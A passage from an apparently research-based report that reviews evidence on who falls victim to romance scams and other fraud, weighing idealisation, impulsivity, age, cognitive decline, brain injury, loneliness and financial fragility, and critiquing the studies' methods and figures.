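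Idealisation looks like a moderate risk factor for being fooled. The paper calls the effect too small to be of much practical use, because each extra point on the idealisation scale multiplied the odds of being fooled by only 1.11 in the first sample and 1.25 in the second. But people typically differed by about four points, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5 in the first sample and 2.5 in the second. The estimate from the second sample rests on a comparison with very few people who had escaped.

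Even so, personality predicted much less here than in the panel study. The models with all six traits scored roughly 0.05 and 0.14, compared with 0.354 in the panel study on the same scale. One reason may be that everyone in these samples had used dating sites, so predicting who had used them could not improve the models' scores.

Among the victims in the second sample, those with stronger romantic beliefs overall were somewhat more likely to have lost money, but idealisation alone did not predict losses. Idealisation may make people more likely to believe in the invented partner, while other factors may determine whether they send money when asked.

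### Telling fake dating profiles from real ones

Whitty (2019), in *Who can spot an online romance scam?*, studied the first step separately by asking 261 people in the United Kingdom to tell fake dating profiles from genuine ones. Each person judged ten genuine profiles and ten that site moderators had identified as scams. On average they got 13.5 of the 20 right, compared with the ten expected from guessing. They accepted about a third of the fakes as genuine, even though they knew they were looking for scams, which people browsing for a partner usually aren't.

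People with stronger romantic beliefs were slightly less accurate, in line with the survey of dating-site users. Those who scored about 14 points higher on the same scale, one standard deviation among the dating-site users, got about a third of a profile fewer right out of 20. People who thought about the future consequences of their actions did better. People who had spotted a dating scam before the study got about 0.7 more profiles right.

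The strongest predictor of accuracy was how long people took. People who took twice as long got about 0.6 more answers right on average. All the predictors together explained only 13% of the differences in accuracy, so whether someone spots a particular fake must depend mostly on other things, including luck.

Impulsive people did better at this task, although impulsivity is more common among victims. Whitty suggests that a first gut feeling can be useful, since many victims remember an early unease that they ignored or let the scammer talk them out of. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that slower answers were better. Impulsive people also tended to answer faster, which would have reduced their advantage in practice.

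Still, the result makes it hard to argue that impulsive people become victims because they cannot recognise a fake profile. Impulsivity, and urgency in particular, may increase the risk later, when an invented partner asks for money at short notice. Neither study can show when the trait matters, because the experiment stopped well before that point and the panel study recorded only whether someone had become a victim.

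The fakes may also have been easier to spot than today's. *Who can spot an online romance scam?* reproduces one example, from "Richkid01", a contractor who writes that he is "in seach of my lost ribs". Scammers now polish their messages with ChatGPT, so readers can no longer count on seeing mistakes like these.

### How much does using dating sites explain?

Whitty's panel study counted everyone who had never fallen for mass-marketing fraud as a non-victim. Everyone in the panel had come across an online scam, but it could have been a fake lottery rather than a romance scam. A married man of sixty who has never used a dating site therefore looks like someone who resisted romance scams. If middle-aged, educated people use dating sites more than others do, they will appear more vulnerable even if they are no easier to deceive.

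Buchanan and Whitty's first sample suggests that this explains much of the pattern. About 65% of the matchmaking company's members who responded had a degree, compared with 39% of the Qualtrics panel, and their average age was 46. Members who had been scammed were only slightly older than the rest, averaging 47.7 years compared with 46.1. The company catered to mature professionals, though, so its members don't represent everyone who dates online. The gap was wider among respondents from the victims' website, where those who had been scammed averaged about 53 and the few who hadn't averaged about 46.

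Buchanan and Whitty did not report whether victims and non-victims differed in education. Other researchers could check, because the data from the victims' website are in the UK Data Archive as Whitty's *Online dating romance scam data* (2018) and include education and income. However, the data include so few non-victims that researchers could detect only a large difference.

Whitty instead measured how often people in the panel used instant messaging, posted pictures and messages, streamed media, shopped online and banked online. More educated people did more of these things, and so did people with high urgency or sensation seeking. Adjusting for these habits shrank the links between falling for online fraud and both education and sensation seeking by about a quarter, the link with urgency by about a fifth, and the link with addictive disposition by a tenth. All four links remained significant,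 so general online activity accounts for only some of the risk. But the habits measured did not include online dating, which matters most for romance scams.

That omission may explain why the studies disagree about sensation seeking. Romance scam victims scored higher on it than the rest of the panel, but among people who had all used dating sites it made no significant difference. On the victims' website, those who had lost money scored slightly lower than those who had not been scammed. People who crave excitement may simply be more willing to try online dating, and so meet more scammers. Willingness to try online dating cannot explain the effect of idealisation, because idealisation distinguished victims from non-victims among people who had all used dating sites. But idealists may still spend longer on the sites or reply to more strangers, and Buchanan and Whitty's analysis did not account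 for this.

The link between education and falling for scams has another possible explanation. Whitty suggests that educated people may feel sure they can recognise a scam and so check less carefully. The panel study did not measure this confidence, and until someone does, the finding gives little reason to think that education itself makes people easier to deceive.

### Traits measured after the scam

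The victims in these surveys answered the questionnaires after the scam, possibly years after, and the experience could have changed how they describe themselves. The clearest example is their low kindness score, which depends on whether they say they phone friends who are ill, cheer up those who seem down, or have helped a neighbour in the past month. Scammers isolate their victims, who often struggle to rebuild friendships afterwards, so victims might score low because they have few or no friends left to phone or cheer up. Whitty raises this possibility, and it is more convincing than the idea that unkind people are easier to seduce.

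Distress from the scam could also raise scores on urgency and addictive disposition. Someone still upset may act more rashly than before, or remember past decisions as more rash than they were. The panel data can't separate these effects from traits the person had before the scam.

For trust, the bias probably runs in the opposite direction. Being cheated by a supposed lover should make people less trusting, so if victims still trust others more than average, they may have been even more trusting before the scam. In *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, clinicians who treat people with brain injuries also said that scammers used clients' trusting personalities to keep them involved. But one therapist admitted to being a bit taken in too, because the messages sounded so convincing.

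Idealisation also seems more likely to fall than to rise after being scammed. Buchanan and Whitty add that if the scam had changed victims' romantic beliefs, the beliefs of those it hurt most should have changed most. They found almost no correlation between romantic beliefs and either distress or the amount of money lost. This argument is indirect, but no similar check supports the findings on urgency or addictive disposition.

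A better study would measure people's traits first and then wait to see who became a victim. It would have to be very large because new victims are rare. Romance scams became known in Britain around 2007, and about a decade later Whitty's panel of nearly 12,000 people contained 200 victims, or roughly twenty new ones a year. Researchers could find more victims among the same number of people by recruiting new members of dating sites, who would also differ less in their exposure to scammers.

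### Newer scams and newer figures

Greed did not distinguish victims in the panel, but it may deserve another look because Whitty's surveys date from before romance-baiting became a large industry. In most romance scams then, the scammer asked for help in an emergency, whereas in romance-baiting the scammer offers the victim a profit. *A scoping review of online romance scams* (2026) sorts 62 studies into those two kinds of scam. Studies that group all romance scam victims together could easily miss a trait that matters for only one kind.

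More recent surveys have not yet replaced the older ones. Snyder and Golladay (2026), in *More Than Just a "Bad" Online Experience*, surveyed 1,511 users of social media and dating apps, a more suitable group than the general public. But they asked about catfishing, in which someone uses a false identity to deceive others but may never take money, so their results are better evidence of who gets deceived than of who pays. Cole (2024), in *SCAMMED BY LOVE*, surveyed 31 Americans who had paid romance scammers an average of $133,647. Twenty-two had a degree and their average age was 52, much like Whitty's victims. But Cole recruited them through community groups and social media and had no comparison group, so the resemblance may reflect who volunteers for such research.

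Police figures also suggest that women are not the typical victims. A City of London detective said men had slightly outnumbered women among British victims for a second year running, according to Decision Marketing's *Wrecking ball*. The force also found that nearly twice as many women as men stayed in contact with the scammer for a year or more. In 2025 men again made more reports, while women lost more money on average, according to Wrotham Parish Council's *Stay alert* (2026). These figures depend on who is willing to report and who was using dating sites that year.

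Gay men may be at particular risk, and averages for all men would hide it. In Buchanan and Whitty's first sample, scammers had fooled 30 of the 124 gay men, about a quarter, compared with about one in six heterosexual men. Nine of the 20 people who had lost money were gay men, although gay men made up 15% of the sample. Nine people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap is large enough to justify testing it in a bigger sample.

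Victims also look older in the newer figures than in Whitty's panel. People aged 55 to 74 accounted for almost half of the £102 million in losses that British victims reported in 2025. People aged 60 or over made 44% of romance fraud complaints to the FBI, whereas only 16% of Whitty's romance scam victims were 55 or over. Part of the gap arises because the FBI complaints include grandparent scams, and people who lose large savings have more reason to complain than people who lose a few hundred pounds. Online dating may also have become more common among older people since Whitty's survey, which would have exposed more of them to scammers without making them any easier to deceive.

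## Are older people easier to defraud?

There is little evidence that older people fall victim to fraud more often than younger people, although recent complaint figures for romance fraud include many victims over 60. There is plenty of evidence that older people lose more each time. Some are also less able to recognise deceit, but this seems to depend more on their memory and reasoning than on their age.

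### How often older people fall victim

*Prevalence of financial fraud and scams among older adults* (Burnes, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) combined 12 surveys of 41,711 people and estimated that 5.4% of older Americans, or about one in eighteen, fall victim to fraud by strangers each year. The data are consistent with rates from 3.2% to 7.6%. The measured rate depends heavily on how interviewers ask. Surveys that described particular kinds of fraud found a rate of 7.1%, while those that asked a single general question found 3.6%. Someone who gave money to a fake charity may not think of it as fraud until an interviewer mentions fake charities.

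The estimate covers only older people who live at home and are cognitively intact, so it leaves out many of those whose judgement is most in doubt. It also cannot show whether older people are defrauded more often than younger people.

Researchers who compare age groups usually find that older people are victims of fraud less often. Americans aged 18 to 59 were more likely than those aged 60 or over to report losing money to fraud in 2024 (Fletcher, 2025, *FTC Data Insights*). DeLiema and Witt (2022), in *Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults*, compared people who had complained to the FTC about losing money with people who had complained about a scam but lost nothing. Older people were significantly less likely to have lost money than people aged 30 or under. This comparison comes closer to measuring susceptibility, because everyone in it had encountered a scam. But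 if older people are more willing than younger people to report a failed scam, they will seem more resistant than they are.

A survey avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on complaints. Parti (2023), in *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?*, surveyed 2,589 American adults from online panels. Online fraud victims under 55 made up 35.3% of the sample and older victims 12.9%, but the sample had about twice as many younger people. The paper's statistical tests imply groups of roughly 1,730 younger and 830 older people, so about 53% of the younger group and 40% of the older group were victims. Rates this high suggest a very broad definition of fraud. Parti also found that older victims were less likely to report a scam, so complaint data probably understate the number of older victims.

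*The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older people are over-represented among victims of online fraud. In Whitty's British panel, however, older members were more likely to have fallen for online fraud. But Whitty recorded whether people had ever been victims, and a 70-year-old has had more years to become one than a 30-year-old.

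Older people's lower rates may simply reflect less exposure to fraud. Parti describes earlier research in which younger and better-educated people encountered more internet fraud, but the differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for time spent online and online shopping. In Parti's own survey, older people who worked full-time were more likely to be victims than those who had retired. In a 2026 survey by AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, those aged 50 to 64 had encountered romance scams at more than twice the rate of those aged 65 or over, probably in part because they are more active online.

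If exposure explains the gap, the gap could close as more older people live their lives online. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) used a long-running American study in which people in later life are asked whether they have been victims of fraud in the past five years. The share who said yes rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. Older people's judgement can hardly have deteriorated that much in fourteen years, so most of the rise must come from more fraud or more willingness to admit it. The question doesn't distinguish losing money from receiving a scam message, so some of the increase may be failed attempts.

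### How much older people lose

The evidence that older victims lose more money is much more consistent. Among people who complained to the FTC in 2024, the median loss was $1,000 for victims in their seventies and about $417 for those in their twenties, according to AARP. For people aged 80 or over, DeLiema and Witt report a median of $1,300 in 2021. The FBI's 2025 data also show larger losses among older people. People in their thirties and forties filed more complaints than people aged 60 or over, according to Fox News, but AARP's *New FBI Report* puts their losses at $4.6 billion, about 40% less than the older group's.

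People aged 60 or over reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020, according to the FTC's latest report on older consumers, published in October 2026 (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). Investment scams, which often began with contact on social media, accounted for $1.06 billion of that, 42% more than the year before (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). Because many victims never complain, the FTC estimates the true total at between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion, a wide range that mostly reflects how little is known about unreported losses.

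Only 6% of older Americans who reported losing money to fraud in 2025 lost $100,000 or more, but they accounted for 70% of the money lost, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). There were 6,769 such victims, up from 1,136 in 2020. That works out to an average loss of about $310,000 each, compared with about $8,500 for the other 94%. The $3 billion total is therefore a poor guide to what a typical older victim loses, which is far below even $8,500.

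Wealth probably explains much of the age gap in losses. Baby boomers, now aged 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth and millennials about 11%, according to Novak. A scammer who persuades two people equally well will take more from the one with a paid-off house and a pension fund. A $1,000 loss may even be a smaller share of an older victim's savings than a $417 loss is of a younger victim's. But a retired person who loses everything has few working years left to earn it back, so the same loss can do more lasting damage.

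### Do criminals seek out older people?

Older people might also be at greater risk because criminals pursue them harder. The most direct evidence is the scam-baiting experiment in which an invented older widow held scammers' attention. For a month, a program answered real scammers' emails in one of five randomly chosen styles. Four were characters (the widow, a naive youth, a rude middle-aged man and a business professional), and the fifth was a control with no particular personality.

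The program drew replies from 296 human scammers. All five styles were about equally likely to get a first reply. Once started, conversations with the widow lasted longest on average, and they were the only ones significantly longer than the control's. However, the researchers did not test the widow against the other characters, and the longest single conversation was with the naive youth, at 31 rounds compared with 30 for the widow's longest.

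The widow also differed from the other characters in ways besides age. She called scammers "darling", apologised when they lost their temper, struggled with technology and believed what they told her. The youth was also gullible and apologetic, and did fairly well too. Scammers may therefore have been responding to a person who seemed trusting and easy to push around. To isolate the effect of age, researchers would need to have characters aged 75 and 35 send the same messages. The experiment also included only three romance scams, so it provides little evidence about how romance scammers choose their victims.

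Mail scammers' own records show that older victims were more likely to have paid more than one scammer, even after researchers accounted for how often each victim had paid before, according to the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency. But the records list only payments, and nobody knows how many letters each person received. An older person who paid three of the hundred scammers who wrote to them may have been harder to fool than a younger person who paid the only one who wrote.

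### Truth bias

Most people assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, a tendency psychologists call truth bias. It is usually sensible, because most of what people hear is true and checking everything would take too long. According to Think Global Health, Natalie Ebner of the University of Florida, who studies fraud against older people, argues that they have a stronger truth bias than younger adults and so are less suspicious.

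A strong truth bias is different from being bad at telling truth from lies. Suppose one person believes 95 of 100 honest messages and 50 of 100 scams, while another believes 50 of the honest messages and 5 of the scams. Both make 55 mistakes, but the first has the stronger truth bias. The first person will lose money, while the second will miss appointments and offend relatives. If older people are like the first person, telling them to be more suspicious would protect them from fraud but also make them reject more honest messages. Helping them tell the two apart would avoid this problem, but it is harder.

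Evidence that trust makes older people more vulnerable to fraud is mixed. Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, asked older Canadians how much they trusted family, friends, neighbours, strangers and people of other religions and nationalities. Fraud victims and non-victims gave similar answers. Being cheated may have made the victims less trusting, as it could have done with the romance scam victims in Whitty's panel. A Chinese study that Shang and colleagues reviewed suggests another explanation, that older people are vulnerable because of credulity, or believing things too easily, rather than trust in general.

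Shang and colleagues describe a view that older people who notice their memory getting worse may compensate by judging more cautiously. That would weaken their truth bias, but it wouldn't help those who don't notice the decline.

### Memory, reasoning and fraud

Judges and colleagues surveyed 151 people in southern Ontario, aged 61 to 88, who managed their own money and had no diagnosis of cognitive impairment. Given a list of 15 kinds of fraud, 51 participants reported falling for at least one since turning 50. These victims rated their own language, memory and attention lower than non-victims rated theirs. The gap in the combined score was 0.65 standard deviations, so roughly three-quarters of the non-victims scored above the average victim.

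Victims also scored lower on conscientiousness and on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. But when Judges and colleagues put the three factors into one model, only cognition predicted who was a victim. They report that a ten-point drop on the cognitive scale, which runs from 24 to 120, makes someone about 11 times as likely to be a victim. This must be a mistake, because the model's odds ratio of 0.93 per point means that a ten-point drop roughly doubles the odds, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 3.6 times.

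Even a doubling may be an overestimate, because the participants rated themselves after the fraud. Someone who has sent money to a fake lottery may well conclude that their mind is declining, and see forgotten words and missed appointments as further evidence.

Studies that don't rely on people's judgments of their own cognition also find a link, but a modest one. Shang and colleagues cite work by Patricia Boyle and colleagues in which people with lower overall cognition were more susceptible to fraud. The correlation was −0.30, so cognition accounted for about 9% of the differences in susceptibility. In more than 60% of the review's studies on the subject, researchers attributed susceptibility to cognitive decline, but that percentage is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, especially when many researchers measure susceptibility with questionnaires instead of recording who loses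 money.

The psychologist Michael Ross and colleagues argue that laboratory tests exaggerate older people's vulnerability to fraud. Younger adults are better than older ones at remembering to carry out a planned task in the laboratory, but older adults do better in everyday life. Ross and colleagues think that experience, settled habits and cautious spending may protect older people from fraud in the same way, which would explain how cognition could decline with age without older people becoming victims more often. But a lifetime of dealing with door-to-door salesmen may not help much against unfamiliar scams.

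### Why mild decline may be the riskiest stage

Risk may not rise steadily as cognition declines. Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021), in *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, interviewed 50 older people in Japan with cognitive decline and 51 without. The first group included people with mild dementia and people with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that does not yet prevent independent living. Participants answered questions about their habits and attitudes, such as whether they pick up the phone as soon as it rings and whether they like being flattered.

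Among people with cognitive decline, those with *better* cognition scored as more vulnerable. The relationship was fairly strong, with a standardised coefficient of 0.46, where 1 would be close to a perfect match. Ueno and colleagues suggest that people with more serious impairment may not understand the scammer's story well enough to act on it. People with mild impairment can follow the story and transfer the money, but may miss the flaw in the story.

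The idea is plausible, but this study gives it only weak support. Answers to the original nine questions were barely correlated, so the researchers dropped three questions. They also used a statistical procedure to select from 20 possible predictors in a group of only 50 people, which makes chance findings likely. People with more serious impairment may also have been less aware of their weaknesses, and so described themselves as safer than they were.

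Parti describes a study of 53 cases of fraud and financial exploitation, which found that strangers were most likely to defraud older people with only mild cognitive or physical impairment. Their behaviour had not yet alarmed their relatives, so nobody had stepped in. Once the impairment becomes obvious, a son or daughter often takes over the bank account. On this explanation, a capable guardian protects people with severe impairment, and those without one could be in more danger than anyone.

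Falling for scams may be an early sign of cognitive decline. Boyle and colleagues found that low scam awareness tends to precede dementia, and Leguizamon and colleagues call susceptibility to financial exploitation an early indicator of later impairment. This makes studies of "healthy" older people harder to interpret. Judges and colleagues excluded anyone with a diagnosis, but some of the victims they studied may have been in the early stages of an undiagnosed illness. Most older people who fall for a scam are not developing dementia, though, since many younger people fall for scams too.

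### Brain injury

Brain injury can happen at any age, so it helps to separate the effects of impairment from those of ageing. Judges and colleagues describe an experiment with adults of all ages in which people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, believed misleading advertisements more readily than did healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The researchers think this region marks questionable ideas as doubtful. If they are right, a person with damage there would have something like an extreme truth bias, whatever their age.

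The 20 Australian clinicians and service providers interviewed for *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury* recalled 34 scams against their clients, half of them romance or friendship scams. Most of the clients had had a stroke or a moderate to severe traumatic brain injury. All 20 interviewees blamed problems with executive function, the abilities people use to plan, weigh risks, control impulses and learn from mistakes. One woman flew to Africa alone with 50 Australian dollars to meet a scammer she thought was her boyfriend, and Australian police had to rescue her. Afterwards she still did not seem to grasp how much danger she had been in.

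Some clients knew the safety advice but could not use it when they needed to. One man could repeat it when prompted but did not think of it in the moment, so he would probably do well on a quiz about scams and still send the money. Four interviewees said that lack of insight spared clients some distress at first, but clients who felt little distress also learned little, and one soon found another scammer.

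Some of these clients may have been old, particularly those who had had strokes, but at least one was young enough to have a child after sex offenders she had met online took advantage of her. The interviews show that the weaknesses researchers associate with old age can leave a much younger person just as vulnerable. They can't show how much brain injury raises the risk, because the researchers deliberately chose people with experience of scams or other cybercrime and interviewed no comparison group.

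### How far age stands in for cognition

In research by Boyle and colleagues, decision-making ability was more closely related to cognition than to age. Older participants tended to make worse decisions, but the correlation with age was −0.26, compared with 0.58 for cognition. Age accounted for about 7% of the differences in decision-making, and cognition for about a third. These figures are only a rough guide to fraud risk because they concern decisions in general, and the link between cognition and fraud itself is weaker.

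Several studies of actual victims found no effect of age. The victims in Judges and colleagues' survey were about a year younger than the non-victims, and age made no difference among the known mail-fraud victims whom DeLiema and colleagues surveyed. Leguizamon and colleagues tested whether information from 2018 predicted who would report fraud in 2022. Age did not, but only 19 of the 304 participants reported fraud, so the result is compatible with ten extra years either nearly doubling the odds or cutting them by a third. A six-question scale of how financially vulnerable people felt did predict fraud, which was later reported by 12.5% of those in the highest third and 1.9% of those in the lowest.

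All three studies concentrated on people in later life, so they are better evidence of how 65-year-olds differ from 80-year-olds than of how 80-year-olds differ from 30-year-olds. Severe impairment is also much more common at 80 than at 30, so age has some value as a warning sign, though it is a crude one. A bank that treated every customer over 70 as impaired would insult many people who manage well and miss younger customers with brain injuries. Age is a better guide to how much money a customer could lose, and that may be reason enough to double-check a large transfer.

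The distinction between age and brain injury also applies to chatbot users. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot, was 76, but he had also had a stroke. A safeguard for users over 70 would have covered him, but not a 40-year-old who had had a similar stroke.

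## Do loneliness, money trouble and lack of company raise the risk of fraud?

Cognition accounts for only a modest part of the differences in who falls for fraud, so researchers have also looked at people's circumstances. Among older fraud victims, those who are lonely or have no savings report more fraud than the rest. It is less clear whether the loneliness or money trouble came before the fraud. Having company also protects people less reliably than routine activity theory predicts.

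### Finding victims through intercepted mail

Much of this evidence comes from DeLiema and colleagues' survey of households whose payments to scammers US postal inspectors had intercepted. The researchers mailed each household a questionnaire and analysed the answers of 823 people aged 60 or over, whose average age was 78. Nearly half lived alone and a third were widowed.

The first batch had 16,903 usable records, or about six per address. That average doesn't show how many households paid more than once, because a few frequent payers can account for a large share of the records. *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors had recorded between 1 and 168 payments per respondent. Intercepted mail also overrepresents frequent payers, since someone who mails twenty envelopes has twenty chances to have one intercepted.

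Scammers' own records give a better estimate. Four mail-fraud businesses tracked more than 1.3 million victims in customer-management software, and postal inspectors later seized the databases. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues found that 62% of the victims had paid more than once and that a small minority bore most of the losses (*Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact*, 2025). The 10,000 most frequent payers each paid between 82 and 562 times (DeLiema and Langton, *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams*, 2021).

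Some repeat victims may be unusually easy to persuade, but paying once also exposes a person to more scams. Scammers trade, rent and sell "suckers lists" of people who have paid, as Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*. A high count of incidents may therefore partly reflect how many scam letters a person received.

### What went with more fraud

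Respondents reported how often in the past year they had paid in response to five kinds of fraud: fake prizes, products or services, investments, charities, and people posing as a relative, friend or lover. The average was 7.6 incidents. DeLiema and colleagues estimated how each factor related to the number of incidents, holding the other factors constant. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

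| Factor | Comparison | Incidents reported | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | One point higher on a scale from 1 to 3 | 46% more | 28% to 67% more |
| Financial fragility | Could not find $2,000 in an emergency, against could | 30% more | 5% to 61% more |
| Lottery playing | Bought both lottery tickets and scratch cards in the past month, against neither | 50% more | 23% to 82% more |
| Habits that bring contact with scammers | One point higher on a scale from 1 to 4 | 44% more | 26% to 65% more |
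| Willingness to take financial risks | One point higher on a scale from 1 to 5 | 14% more | 7% to 22% more |
| Time online | One point higher on a scale from 1 to 4 | 14% fewer | 3% to 24% fewer |
| Age | 80 or over, against 60 to 69 | 6% more | 17% fewer to 35% more |
| Living with others | Against living alone | 2% more | 18% fewer to 26% more |
| Contact with friends and family | One point higher on a scale from 1 to 4 | 6% fewer | 15% fewer to 3% more |
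| Seeking financial advice | One point higher on a scale from 1 to 4 | 10% more | 2% fewer to 23% more |

The loneliness score averages three answers, about how often people feel left out, lack companionship and feel isolated. Each extra point goes with 1.46 times as many reported incidents, and the highest score is two points above the lowest. Someone who often has all three feelings would therefore report about 2.1 times as many incidents (1.46 × 1.46) as someone who hardly ever has any of them. Most people's scores are closer together than that, and a typical difference of 0.6 points goes with about 26% more incidents.

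These percentages are approximate. A few people reported as many as 50 incidents, so the researchers analysed the logarithm of the count to limit their influence on the results. A third of the sample reported no incidents, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have added a small amount to every count first.

The survey's finding that age had no effect is compatible with the scammers' records, in which older victims paid again more often. *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023) found that victims in their seventies and eighties had a 9% greater risk of another payment than victims in their fifties. A survey of 823 people could easily miss an effect that small. People who spent more time online reported less fraud, probably because everyone in the sample came from a household that had answered scams by mail.

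Financial fragility is different from low income, which made no significant difference once the model included fragility. People without an emergency fund have a reason to hope that a prize is real. In earlier research that DeLiema and colleagues describe, financially fragile people were more likely to lose money to scams that offer an opportunity, such as fake jobs, grants and lotteries. But the survey asked about fraud over the past year and about current savings, so a person who has paid scammers seven or eight times may have no emergency fund because they lost it to the fraud.

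People who buy lottery tickets probably like the idea of paying a little for a chance to win a lot, which is also what a sweepstakes scam offers. Buying the tickets is unlikely, by itself, to make anyone fall for a scam.

### When researchers counted the envelopes instead

The link between loneliness and fraud looks weaker when researchers don't rely on victims' own reports. In *Self-Reported Fraud versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the same analysis on self-reported fraud and on the number of payments postal inspectors had recorded for each household. Lottery playing and willingness to take risks were associated with more fraud on both measures. Loneliness was significant only for self-reported incidents, while low contact with friends and family was significant only for recorded payments.

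The postal records cover only one kind of fraud, and a spouse may have sent the money, so they are not necessarily a better measure than the questionnaire. A romance scam by telephone would appear in the questionnaire but not in the records, and loneliness may matter most in such scams. But people who feel lonely may also remember more bad experiences or be more likely to describe a disappointing purchase as fraud. The data fit either explanation, so the 46% figure is weaker evidence than the result for lottery playing.

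### Why company did not protect people

Routine activity theory predicts that victims with capable guardians around them will be defrauded less often. Neither living with others, nor frequent social contact, nor seeking financial advice significantly reduced the number of incidents people reported. Still, people with daily contact were estimated to have about 17% fewer incidents than those with almost none, and the data are compatible with a reduction of almost 40%. Given this and the result from the postal records, it is too early to conclude that contact offers no protection.

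Scammers tell their victims to keep quiet, and a spouse who doesn't know about a payment can't object to it. DeLiema and colleagues also point out that people sometimes hear about a fraudulent scheme through friends, as when a Ponzi scheme spreads through a community whose members trust one another. In such cases, having more friends increases a person's exposure to fraud.

People who asked for financial advice more often reported slightly *more* fraud. The result was significant when the researchers used only complete questionnaires, and when DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Financial Victimization Severity Among Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams*, counted how many types of fraud and financial abuse people had suffered. The advice may have come after the loss, for example when a relative started checking the victim's bank statements. The question also covered advice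 from anyone the respondent knew and trusted, which for a romance scam victim could include the scammer.

A more basic problem is that someone at every address had already paid. If a son throws away the first scam letter before his mother sees it, her address never reaches the inspectors' list. The survey therefore includes only households where any guardian had failed at least once, so it can test only whether guardians limit further losses. Testing whether they prevent fraud altogether requires a comparison with people who never paid.

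Studies that compare victims with non-victims give more support to the idea that lack of company raises the risk of fraud. Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues (2022), in *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*, found that victims lived alone more often than non-victims and went out less. In "special fraud", criminals typically pose as a relative or colleague by telephone or postcard, so another person in the house could help check the story. Parti describes a 1995 survey of 745 Americans over 50 who had fallen for telemarketing fraud. Most had an active social life, but they were more likely to live alone than others their age, and less likely than non-victims to seek advice about money.

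Parti also cites the study of 53 cases of fraud and financial exploitation, in which people defrauded by strangers were more often childless and without relatives nearby than people exploited by someone they trusted. That comparison is weak evidence that relatives act as guardians. Someone who has no relatives cannot be exploited by them, so the difference would appear even if relatives never prevented any fraud.

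### Lonely in company

People can also have company without feeling supported. Loneliness is the gap between the relationships someone has and the ones they want, so two people with the same number of friends can differ greatly in how lonely they feel. *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support* (Weissberger, 2024) reviews research in which the older people at highest risk of financial exploitation had large social networks but felt little support. *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Age* (Han, 2024) found that, among 115 older people, those with deeper relationships had lower financial vulnerability, while the number of relationships made no difference.

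Weissberger surveyed 342 Israelis aged 60 or over. Lonelier people scored as more vulnerable to exploitation, but the link was half as strong among those who felt well supported as among those who felt poorly supported. Among the oldest people with strong support, the link was no longer significant. This may be one reason why simply living with someone might not help.

However, the vulnerability scale asks people how likely someone is to want to take their money, whether they are satisfied with how it is managed, and whether their relationships are strained. Lonely people may therefore score as more vulnerable without being any easier to defraud. Much of the research on loneliness has the same problem, because actual fraud is rare and researchers rely on questionnaires, which give every participant a score.

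### A fake scam that loneliness did not predict

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) tested people with a simulated scam instead of a questionnaire about vulnerability. They invented a government agency and contacted 644 older people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 86, by mail, email and telephone. The messages warned of suspicious activity that could affect their Social Security and Medicare benefits. Of those contacted, 106 went along with the caller or gave away personal information, 97 responded but were suspicious, and 441 neither answered the calls nor phoned in.

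The three groups were similar in loneliness, well-being and number of social contacts. The study was large enough to detect a moderate difference in loneliness, so this result is evidence against the idea that lonely people are easier to deceive in general, and against the common suggestion that they pick up the phone just to hear a voice. The result for financial fragility is less informative because only 27 participants were financially fragile.

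But the Chicago caller only described a problem with a benefits account, without offering friendship or a prize or spending weeks building a relationship. Loneliness may make people more responsive to scams that provide company. In a study Weissberger cites, lonelier victims of telemarketing fraud had more weekly contact with telemarketers and lost more money. Another study suggests that lonely people are easier to persuade because they tend to agree with others in conversation. But if that were the whole explanation, lonelier people should have been more susceptible to the Chicago calls too.

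### Does loneliness come before fraud or after it?

To learn which comes first, researchers have to measure people's circumstances and then follow them. Lichtenberg, Sugarman and colleagues (2016) did this in *Psychological and Functional Vulnerability Predicts Fraud Cases in Older Adults*, using the large American survey that Leguizamon and colleagues later used. Over four years, 4.3% of participants reported a new case of fraud. People with more symptoms of depression in 2008 were more likely to report one, and the most psychologically vulnerable were more than twice as likely as others to be defrauded. This is good evidence that distress can precede fraud, but depression is a different condition from loneliness, even if the two often occur together.

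In Leguizamon and colleagues' more recent analysis, a six-question scale predicted fraud, but household income did not. One question asks how often people wish they had someone to talk to about financial decisions, which comes closer to the kind of company that might matter. Others ask about anxiety over money and how often someone has talked them into spending or donating when they didn't want to at first. The scale may predict fraud partly because it identifies people who had already been exploited, and the analysis cannot show how much the wish for someone to talk to contributed.

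There is only weak evidence that bereavement makes older people fall for scams, though it is a popular explanation. *Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization* (Sur, DeLiema and Brown, 2021) used repeated interviews with the Chicago cohort that later received the fake scam calls. People who had been through negative life events were no more likely to report fraud. This doesn't rule out an effect of losing a spouse in particular, but being married made no difference in the survey of mail-fraud victims either.

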